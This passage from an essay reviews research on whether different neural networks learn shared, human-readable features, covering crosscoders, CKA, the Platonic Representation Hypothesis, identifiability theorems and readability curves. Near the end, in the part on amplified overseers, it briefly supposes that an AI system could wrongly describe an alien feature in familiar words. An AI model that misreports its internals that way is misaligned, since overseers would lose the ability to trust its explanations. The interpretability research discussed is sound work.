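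| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political latents, but not the copyright latent. The DeepSeek result is only a partial replication because the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3 8B.

The researchers steered Llama and Qwen on 30 prompts each at a range of strengths and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. The Qwen latent could raise or lower Qwen's alignment with party narratives but had almost no effect on Llama. The Llama latent had no effect on Qwen.

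The crosscoder might have missed a counterpart in the other model, so they also checked for one with a second method. They trained a linear map between the two models, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered both models. Claude rated the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. All the latents in the table scored 5, the maximum. However, a poor map would make every latent seem exclusive. This is less of a worry for Llama and Qwen, since Kim and colleagues found that smaller models from the two families align well, but they did not screen GPT-OSS.

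A latent can be exclusive to Qwen even if Llama contains just as much information about the subject. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direct linear equivalent of Qwen's direction, not that it lacks the concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. They also report that most latents in the exclusive partitions captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. Across five training runs with different seeds or partition sizes, the main Qwen latent appeared every time and the American exceptionalism latent four times, but narrower latents, such as one for the sovereignty of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

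Like SharedSAE, this design partly determines its own result. The crosscoder reserves a fixed share of latents for each model, and training tends to fill them however similar the models are, so the number of exclusive latents doesn't measure how much two models differ. The evidence for real differences comes from steering, which confirmed differences concerning politics, copyright and, in one further GPT-OSS latent, the model's identity as ChatGPT. We would expect developers and their training data to differ on these subjects. But the researchers selected latents that looked concerning, so they would probably have passed over a difference in how two models represent grammar or arithmetic.

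## Comparing whole representation spaces

Most of the comparisons so far match particular neurons, latents or attention heads. Researchers can avoid this matching, along with the instability of SAEs, by testing whether two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. For example, if one model's activation for a photograph of a wolf is close to its activation for a dog and far from its activation for a lorry, they check whether the same is true of the other model. This comparison uses only similarities within each model, so the models can have different numbers of dimensions and can even receive different kinds of input, such as a photograph for one and its caption for the other.

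### Two ways to score an arrangement

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities at once. For n inputs, take the dot product of every pair of activations in model A and put the results in an n × n table, K_A. Do the same for model B, then centre both tables so that every row and column averages zero. The score is

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two tables' matching entries. Each ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional and can fall as low as 0.

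Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores the distances and uses only the identity of the closest inputs. If N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in model A, then

overlap = average over all i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and k is the number of neighbours listed for each. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, each input has 999 possible neighbours, and 10 of them are on model A's list. If model B is unrelated to A, each of its 10 neighbours has a 10/999 chance of being on A's list too, so the expected overlap is about 1%.

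The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose two invented models each place six words on a line:

| | dog | wolf | car | lorry | rose | tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 1 when k = 1. But vehicles are closer to animals than flowers are in one model, while flowers are closer in the other, and CKA is only 0.25.

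### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about whole spaces, that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are two shadows of the same world, and models that learn enough from either will come to represent that world.

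Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more benchmark tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each captioned image, they measured how many of its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's representation space were also among its ten nearest in a language model's. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

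The overlap never exceeded 0.16, which is far above chance but means that, on average, two models shared fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain. They also expected exceptions, because a model built for one narrow task, such as predicting protein structures, might rely on shortcuts that other models don't share.

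### How model size inflates the scores

The hypothesis depends on scores rising as models improve, but better models are usually larger, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can raise the scores. One reason is the number of dimensions. Because random vectors in a large space are nearly all at right angles, the table of dot products has large entries where an input meets itself and small ones elsewhere, so even two unrelated models produce similar tables. The average CKA under random pairing is

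√(P_A P_B) / (n − 1)

where P_A and P_B are the effective numbers of dimensions over which each model's activations spread. If both are 200 and there are 1,024 inputs, unrelated models will score about 0.20. The chance level for neighbour overlap stays at k/(n − 1) however many dimensions the models have.

The number of layers also affects the reported score. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so the highest score will tend to be higher for the deeper models even if every score is due to chance.

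Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and took the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold t:

calibrated score = (score − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if the score is below t

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but that there is little evidence of convergence on the arrangement as a whole. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

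In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove real convergence, because the highest score and the highest chance level may come from different pairs of layers. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.50 and its highest chance level is 0.20, while a larger model has 0.60 and 0.45. If the thresholds equal the chance levels, the calibrated scores are 0.30/0.80 = 0.38 and 0.15/0.55 = 0.27. The larger model now seems less similar, even if the layers that gave its best score have a low chance level.

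They tested this on four families of language models. The size trend in the table is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with a vision model, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Size trend before calibration | Size trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

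Calibration preserved the trend in only one of the four model families, Pythia. Shi and colleagues had predicted a drop there too. The result still fits their explanation, because Pythia's CKA grew faster with model size than the highest chance level did. When they chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

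Their explanation doesn't account for all their results. They predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would also keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best pair, but it reversed to −0.88. They also tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, so those trends could easily be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues also found that preprocessing can reverse the size trends. When they clipped extreme activation values before comparing models, as Huh and colleagues had, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When they only scaled each activation to length one, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. A trend that can be reversed by such a routine choice is poor evidence for or against convergence.

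### Neighbours, distances and larger test sets

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) investigated which of these differences explains why the two measures behave differently after calibration. It compared models using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Two models agree if their trees link the same pairs, whatever the lengths of the links. Tree overlap survived calibration and rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did.

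They then gave shared links less weight when the two models disagreed about their length. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. A stricter test is bound to give lower scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. But scores also rose less with model size as the test became stricter, which is more informative. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

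There is little evidence for the global half of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the input to the rest. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by two models' trees, so tree overlap is mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1. The other links matched more often than chance, but no trend with size has been established.

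Even the agreement on neighbours is less local than it sounds, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1% of the data. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of candidate neighbours to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be another vehicle, which both models will find. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap hardly changed. They infer that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

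They also checked whether the original trend continues in newer language models. Models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge than those in the 2024 study were not more similar to vision models, although the trend partly continued on simpler language benchmarks. The vision models in this check were all versions of DINOv2, which may have limited the agreement.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to scale, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer to the input. That seems compatible with Koepke and colleagues' reading, because models that represent fine detail similarly should pass this stricter test. In Shi and colleagues' measurements, doubling the number of images reduced the typical overlap between a vision model and a language model by about a third, and between two vision models by about 14%. Pythia-410M models trained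 from different seeds did pass the test, with their overlap falling by less than 1%.

Most of this dispute therefore concerns the hardest case, in which one model processes only pictures and the other only text. Language models' representations are far more similar to each other. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models long captions of photographs and measured the distances between each model's representations of captions within a single category, such as one breed of dog. The correlations between models' distances were 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. These figures matter more than the 0.16 for pictures and captions to anyone hoping to transfer findings from one language model to another.

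### Translating between spaces

If two spaces have the same arrangement, we should be able to line them up without being told which points correspond, as we could with two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) does this for embedding models with vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both.

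In one test, vec2vec translated vectors into the space of an embedding model called GTR. The nearest true GTR vector, out of those for 8,192 texts, belonged to the right text 99% of the time. Optimal transport, a standard alternative, almost never found the right text, although its translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 to the correct vectors, compared with 0.80 for vec2vec. High cosine similarity is evidently a poor measure of translation quality here, and finding the right text is the more demanding test.

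This is stronger evidence of a shared arrangement than a CKA score, because a translator trained without pairs can use only the arrangement. But all the texts in this test came from one collection of questions and answers, and both models had learned from text. The result doesn't show that vec2vec could translate between pictures and captions, whose representations Koepke and colleagues found to differ in fine detail.

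### Comparing models with brains

Brain recordings are the most direct way to test whether networks share anything with people, which the comparisons above do not test. Typically, volunteers read or listen to a text in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, and a language model processes the same text. Researchers then train a linear map to predict the brain activity from the model's activations. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is called the brain score. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which used this approach.

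*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compares more than 600 language and vision models with the brain. Models that performed better also matched brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. During training, the match with the brain improved before performance did. The study presents these results as convergent evolution, in which brains and networks arrive separately at similar solutions. However, the 0.89 correlation is probably based on few models. If each model counts once, the reported significance level implies about 35 language models.

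Size may also inflate brain scores, much as it inflates CKA, because a larger model gives the linear map more numbers to work with. According to a review by López-Cardona and colleagues, Lin and colleagues compared trained language models with untrained ones of the same design and size. Once they controlled for the number of dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. In another study in the review, models trained on 100 million words matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

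Brain scores may not distinguish models very well either. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that models with very different designs and training match neural data about equally well, especially when the mapping is flexible. The models may all share whatever properties matter for matching the brain, or the measure may be too coarse to separate them.

Comparing models with human judgement avoids some of these problems. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models arrange colour names much as people perceive the colours, even though the models learned only from how the words occur in text. This is clear evidence of shared structure, though in a domain that people had already mapped.

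A match with the brain wouldn't make a model's features interpretable, because people can't report most of what their brains compute. They recognize faces, for example, without being able to say how. A network could share such a feature with people, and an interpreter could still be unable to describe it.

### From spaces back to features

CKA and neighbour overlap can't identify features because they don't depend on the directions in which a model stores them. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves every dot product unchanged, so the rotated copy would score 1 against the original on both measures. Yet each neuron's activity in the copy would be a mixture of many neurons' activity in the original.

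A high score also doesn't show why two inputs are neighbours, so two spaces can match on every neighbour even if neither has a single readable feature. Landau and Keren (2026) make a related point in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog, correlation alone can't settle whether the state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". They argue that researchers also have to examine how the rest of the system uses the state, as mechanistic interpretability tries to do.

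Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) connect representation spaces to features in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They propose that every input has a few attributes, which are the same whichever model processes it, and that each model gives each attribute its own direction and weight. A husky and a wolf share many attributes, so they are likely to be neighbours in any good model. But if one model gives more weight to "wild" than another does, the distance between them will differ. This would explain why models agree more on neighbours than on distances.

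To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues trained SAEs on a range of image and text models, then compared the models again using latents instead of the original activations. Agreement between image and text models often increased. This suggests that shared features account for much of the similarity between whole spaces, although the comparison scores all the latents together, so it does not show which ones correspond. Agreement between language models and text embedding models was also higher for common words than for rare ones. Similarly, common latents are the most likely to reappear when researchers retrain an SAE.

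## Why features might recur, and whether recurring features are readable

Bangachev and colleagues assume that inputs have attributes which any good model will represent. Researchers have given several reasons to expect this, based on a theorem about models with the same outputs, the order in which networks learn, and the number of tasks they have to perform. The reason matters for interpretability because people probably have many of the features that any successful system needs, but may not have many of those that recur only because networks share training data and objectives.

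### When equal outputs force equal representations

Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters exactly. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the outputs. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked whether the outputs might still determine a network's activations. Their theorem covers models that compute the probability of each answer y as

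p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

In a language model, x is the text so far, f(x) is the activation just before the last linear layer, and g(y) is a list of learned numbers for the token y. The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens a and b cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

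f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b))

If activations have M dimensions, M pairs of tokens give M linear equations. As long as the differences between token vectors are linearly independent in both models, the equations have one solution, f′(x) = A f(x), where the matrix A is the same for every text.

For example, take two invented models with two dimensions and three tokens. The first has the token vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the first model's activation is (2, 1), its dot products with the token vectors are 0, 2 and 1. The second model gives the same dot products only when its activation is (1, 1). In general, the activation (s, t) in the first model corresponds to (s − t, t) in the second.

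The independence condition requires more tokens than dimensions. Language models easily meet this requirement. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. The rest of the network can have any design, so the theorem would apply to both a transformer and Mamba.

The linear map A takes each feature direction in one model to a direction in the other. If an activation in the first model is a sum of a few feature directions, the corresponding activation in the second is a sum of the mapped directions with the same coefficients. So if Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem applies to one model's features, it applies to the other's. But A can stretch the space, which changes lengths and angles. An SAE's loss depends on both, so SAEs trained on the two models could still learn different latents.

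Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers should always state which transformations they treat as leaving a representation unchanged. For example, a general linear map can change the cosine similarities that a rotation preserves. This kind of difference may be why Lan and colleagues found much higher similarity between matched latents with SVCCA, which tolerates stretching, than with RSA.

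Roeder and colleagues tested their result on the four released sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. The last layer's activations were much more correlated between models than those of three earlier layers. That fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. But we would expect the last layer's activations to be the most correlated anyway, because it is closest to the output.

### Nearly equal outputs may not be enough

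Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the conclusion can fail completely when the outputs are only close. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra prediction error from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct.

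The weak point is the tokens to which both models give low probability. Suppose two models give the same probability to every token except two. One model gives those two tokens probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and the other gives them the reverse. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.0005. Yet the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is 4.6 in one model and −4.6 in the other, and the proof depends on such ratios being equal across the models.

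Nielsen and colleagues used this to build pairs of models with unrelated activations. They shuffled the token vectors, moved the activations to match, and then lengthened the token vectors, which makes both models more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. After the best linear alignment, the average correlation between the two models' activations never exceeded 0.001.

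They also found a milder case in image classifiers that compress each picture into two numbers. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but a correlation of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the constructed pairs, because the two classifiers gave different outputs (the KL divergence was about 1.1) despite performing equally well, and because two dimensions leave little room for ten classes. In separate experiments on artificial data, networks with wider layers had more similar outputs and more similar representations.

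Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a measure of closeness that does guarantee similar activations. The logit distance d compares the models' logits, the scores f(x)·g(y), and gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones. Ordinary training minimizes something much closer to KL divergence, which limits the logit distance only through

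d² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

where τ is the lowest probability that either model gives to any token. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't be above 1/50,000, so the factor in brackets is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would guarantee almost nothing.

In one experiment relevant to readability, they trained a "teacher" network to recognize 33 classes of bird and 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. They trained "student" networks to imitate only the teacher's class predictions, then checked whether a linear classifier could predict the attributes from each student's last layer.

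| Network | Bird class correct | Attribute correct |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained on logit differences | 92% | 72–75% |

Guessing would get about 3% of the attributes right. The first student was as good as its teacher at the task, but its last layer had lost nearly all the properties that a person would recognize. That layer had only ten dimensions, and a larger student might have kept more. The teacher also represented the attributes because its training rewarded it for doing so. Still, two networks can give much the same answers when only one has readable features.

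Networks trained in the ordinary way often resemble each other, as the retrained Pythia models do. Since the guarantee is so weak, Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else must contribute to the resemblance, possibly the way networks learn early in training.

Most interpretability research looks at middle layers, which these theorems don't cover. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to them by assuming that the layers after the one being studied stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If two such networks have the same outputs, a rotation, perhaps with a reflection or a shift, aligns them at that layer up to an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The square root is 0 if the later layers preserve distances exactly, 0.46 at L = 0.1, and 1.73 at L = 1. Nelson and colleagues say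 L is difficult to measure in practice.

The predicted rotation agrees with McCann's finding that a single rotation aligned most of the activity of two Pythia-70M networks. For two Pythia-160M networks, Nelson and colleagues found an average error of 15% of the width of the activation space after the best rotation, and 13% after the best linear map. They consider this excellent alignment, but errors of this size still allow considerable differences in rare features.

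They also separate two properties that discussions of universality often treat as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining always produces the same one. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that generated the data. A network could learn the same wrong representation every time it is trained, so statistical identifiability doesn't imply structural identifiability.

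The proof of structural identifiability needs much stronger assumptions. The factors must be independent, the process that turns them into data must roughly preserve distances, and the model must reconstruct the data perfectly. A white square sliding across a black image is a suitable case, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. The equivalent for text is hard to identify.

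### Learning the same things in the same order

In the interview with Patel, Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, linked universality to a theory of why larger models perform better. On this view, models trained on similar data learn the same features in roughly the same order. They might start with short sequences of words, then learn to complete repeated sequences, and later to put a full stop after the number in a list.

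The theory is the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues (2023). It treats what a network learns as a set of separate units, called quanta. Each quantum helps with some share of the predictions, and a network learns the most widely useful ones first. Suppose the k-th quantum matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), for some positive number α. A network that has learned the first n will still make avoidable errors on the rest, which add up to about

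1/(n+1)^(α+1) + 1/(n+2)^(α+1) + … ≈ 1/(α n^α)

If α is 1, going from 1,000 quanta to 2,000 halves the remaining error. Performance can therefore improve smoothly with size even if a network learns each quantum suddenly.

If so, universality would mean that a network with 2,000 quanta has all those of a network with 1,000, plus another thousand that are useful less often. Almost all the work of interpreting a small model would then carry over to a large one, though the large model's extra features would still need interpreting.

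Some of the evidence fits. The 1-back attention heads develop at consistent times across Pythia seeds, and common SAE latents reappear more reliably than rare ones. But the pattern in the latents could come from the extraction method, which has more trouble with rare features. Patel also wondered why curriculum learning (presenting the data in a chosen order) doesn't help, as it should if networks always learn things in the same order. Douglas replied that both Gemini papers mention some use of it. The objection isn't decisive, because a network that finds the best order by itself would gain little from being given it.

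The larger assumption is that quanta are features. A quantum is something a network can do, and two networks may do the same thing by representing different properties. The theory also assumes that some quanta are clearly more useful than others, since otherwise they would have no fixed order.

### Many tasks and an accurate picture of the world

In the same interview, Bricken gave a different reason, based on simulations in which simple agents were given some tools and objects. The agents learned an accurate representation of the objects once they had to perform more than a certain number of tasks. He was addressing the possibility that evolution gave animals perception that is useful but inaccurate. For instance, people might survive better if they saw every venomous animal as flashing neon pink. Bricken didn't name the study, but he was probably referring to evolutionary simulations that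 Berke and colleagues published in 2022.

An agent can represent two objects identically only if no task requires it to treat them differently. For example, 16 objects form 120 pairs. If each task sorts the objects at random into two groups, then after one task the agent can still confuse about 60 of the pairs without making a mistake. After ten tasks, the expected number is 120/2¹⁰, or about 0.12, so the agent very likely has to tell all 16 objects apart.

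Predicting text involves an enormous number of tasks in this sense, which led Bricken to hope that language models learn "genuine features about the world". But the tasks also have to be varied, because if none of them depends on an object's colour, the agent can ignore colour no matter how many tasks there are.

The argument also concerns what information a system keeps, and implies little about how the system arranges it. An agent could distinguish the 16 objects by shape and colour, or by an arbitrary code that no other agent would use. Roeder and colleagues' theorem partly addresses the arrangement. Each pair of tokens in the theorem works like a task, and because the last layer can only read activations linearly, enough tasks determine the arrangement up to a linear map. This reasoning doesn't apply to earlier layers, because their activations can be read nonlinearly.

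### A test case with a known solution

Researchers can check these arguments on arithmetic problems that mathematicians already understand. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on group operations, which are rules for combining two elements of a set into a third. One example is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7.

A network can solve this by placing numbers around a circle. For a frequency k, the number a goes at the angle 2πka/113, and each possible answer c to the sum a + b gets the score

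cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise. Any one of the 56 distinct frequencies could in principle identify the correct answer, but the best wrong answer always scores 0.998, only just below the correct answer's 1. Using several frequencies helps because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one frequency usually scores much lower on another. If a network adds the scores for the frequencies 16, 30 and 56, the correct answer gets 3 and the best wrong answer gets 2.36.

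Chughtai and colleagues trained four networks on this task from different seeds:

| Seed | Main frequencies | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 0.00000019 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 | 0.00000039 |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 | 0.00000034 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 0.00000015 |

These frequencies accounted for 95–98% of the variation in each network's logits. All four networks solved the task almost perfectly with the same kind of feature, but only one frequency, 56, appeared in more than one network. If each network's frequencies were random, we would expect about 1.3 matches among the six pairs of networks, so there is no sign that the networks share frequencies more often than chance would predict.

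The networks also show that pairs like those Nielsen and colleagues constructed can arise in ordinary training. Any two of these networks give nearly identical probabilities to the correct answers. But waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs, so no linear map can turn the features of seed 1 into those of seed 2.

Text is probably a more favourable case for universality than modular addition. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number on the clock by the same nonzero constant can turn any frequency into any other without affecting addition. No frequency is more useful than the rest, so chance determines which ones a network learns. In text, a feature for a common language helps with far more predictions than one for a rare abbreviation, so under the quantization model, networks should agree on it. Features may therefore recur more when one solution is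 clearly better than when many are equally good.

The networks use different frequencies, but this hardly matters for interpretation. Someone who knows the general method can quickly understand another network by checking which frequencies it uses. Researchers need the same family of solutions to recur, and they need someone who understands that family. In this case, it relies on trigonometry that people had understood for centuries.

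### From shared features to readable ones

Patel asked whether universality should make people worry less that advanced AI will think in alien ways. Bricken said that this was why he had brought it up "as the optimistic take". The argument behind their exchange has five steps:

1. Systems that must predict the world well, or act on it in many ways, come to represent properties that it really has.
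2. Different systems of this kind therefore learn much the same features.
3. People are systems of this kind.
4. Capable networks therefore share many features with people.
5. If people have a feature themselves, they can recognize it in a network, state what it is and test it.

The conclusion is that most features of capable networks will be readable.

The many-tasks argument gives some support to the idea that good predictors represent real properties. But an accurate representation can concern properties that nobody pays attention to, since language models learn from text that includes web addresses, encoded data and what Bricken called "garbage". The Base64 latent for readable text tracks a real property of strings, yet the team took some time to work it out.

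Accurate systems also may not need to have the same features. The arithmetic networks learned several equally good sets of features, and the two kinds of bird student reached the same accuracy with very different last layers. The evidence from retrained language models is more encouraging, but those models share the same data and design.

Treating people as systems of the same kind seems to me the weakest step, and Bricken raised the difficulty himself.

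He pointed out that models are far better than people at predicting the next token, and that predicting the internet is very different from anything people do. Two language models share an objective and much of their training text with each other but not with people, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they agree with people.

For example, two models might both learn to recognize a website by small punctuation habits that no reader had noticed. Their latents for those habits would match as closely as their latents for a familiar feature.

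The best reply is that people wrote most of the text. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this argument. They assume that hidden, human-interpretable concepts generate the text, and that each concept takes a limited number of values. Under mild further conditions, a model that learns to predict the next token will approximately represent the logarithm of each concept's probability given the text so far, up to a linear map.

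However, the proof applies to hidden variables whether or not people have names for them. The conclusion that the features are readable depends instead on the assumption about how text arises. That assumption is plausible for the topic of a sentence or the mood of a speaker, but much less plausible for statistical traces that writers leave without knowing it.

Finally, people can't always state the features they have, as face recognition shows. They can also read features they didn't have before, as the team did with the Base64 latent. So the conclusion could be true even where networks and people don't share features. The argument does support the claim that language models will keep many familiar features as long as they have to predict human writing, but it gives no reason to think they won't add unfamiliar ones.

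### The rise and fall of readability

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) describes a curve that relates readability to capability. He based the post on long exchanges with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, but stressed that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

The curve starts high because anyone can interpret the coefficients of very simple models such as linear regression. It falls as models become more complex. Olah's explanation was that these models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match the right concepts. More capable models can express the right concepts, so readability rises again. Around human level it starts to fall for good, as models move on to concepts that are just as crisp but "quite alien".

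The evidence for the rising part of the curve was Olah's experience with image models, particularly that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, though those two models also differ in design. In language models, universal neurons, which are mostly easy to interpret, made up a smaller share of neurons in GPT2-medium than in GPT2-small. This doesn't support the curve, but a share of neurons is a poor measure of how readable a whole model is.

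Another difficulty is that a language model can be far above human level at predicting tokens and below it at planning a journey, so it would make more sense to draw a separate curve for each domain. The same model could then have familiar features for everyday objects and alien ones for the statistics of web pages.

Features may eventually become harder to read as models get stronger, because training rewards accurate predictions whether or not people would recognize the concepts behind them. Once a model has learned the best concepts that people have for some subject, it can improve further only by combining them in new ways or by finding better ones. Universality would not prevent this. If the better concepts are crisp, several strong models might well find the same ones, and features would then recur more reliably while becoming harder to read.

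### Whether alien features break down into familiar ones

Bricken doubted the fall mainly because he thought complex behaviour should break down into simpler parts. A chess player who makes a brilliant move can usually give reasons for it, and Bricken thought researchers should be able to extract such reasons from a network even if the network can't state them. According to Hubinger, Olah had a similar hope and compared interpretation to reverse compilation, which recovers source code from a finished program. Olah hoped the result would describe the network faithfully and that people could understand it, though it might be as enormous as the Linux kernel.

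The arithmetic networks are encouraging because each part of their method is elementary, even though few people would think of adding numbers by comparing waves. Leask's results are more mixed. The latent for Einstein decomposed into recognizable parts, but the decomposition of the whole dictionary was far from complete.

Breaking a network into simple parts is also not enough to understand it. Every network already consists of simple multiplications and additions, and we learn almost nothing about what it is doing by checking them. Useful parts have to be few enough to survey and large enough to be meaningful. Patel questioned whether such parts must exist, and whether an SAE would find them if they did.

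Even a good breakdown of a feature into simpler ones can fail to explain why they are combined. A network with 10,000 simple features has about 167 billion possible combinations of three. For example, a model for predicting crop disease might have a feature that is active only when a field has a certain soil, a certain slope and a dry April. This feature is readable in the sense used here, because a farmer could state what activates it and test how it affects the prediction. The farmer might still have no idea why those three conditions matter together. That could be enough for checking the model's behaviour, but probably not for deciding whether to trust it in a new region.

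Hubinger objected for a different reason: he thought the final fall in readability resulted from assuming that an unaided person does the interpreting. With an "amplified" overseer, such as a person working with AI systems, readability might keep rising or level off at a high value. This is plausible for features that are hard to interpret only because they take a lot of time or specialist knowledge. But if no person can follow the explanation, the overseer needs another way to test it, because an AI system could wrongly describe an alien feature in familiar words.

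## Reading models that know more than people

Systems that outperform people are the obvious place to look for features beyond human understanding, if they exist, but high performance alone doesn't show that a system has them. A chess engine might beat a grandmaster only because it examines more positions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) list three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack.

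A feature that carries new knowledge can be hard to interpret for different reasons. Perhaps nobody has examined it closely, in which case more work would solve the problem. People may be able to grasp it but have no word for it yet, and then a new term would be enough. Or it may have no short description, so that the only accurate account of it would be very long, and neither more work nor a new term would help much.

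### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess system from DeepMind, combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. AlphaZero was trained only on games against itself, so its network can't have learned human concepts by imitating people.

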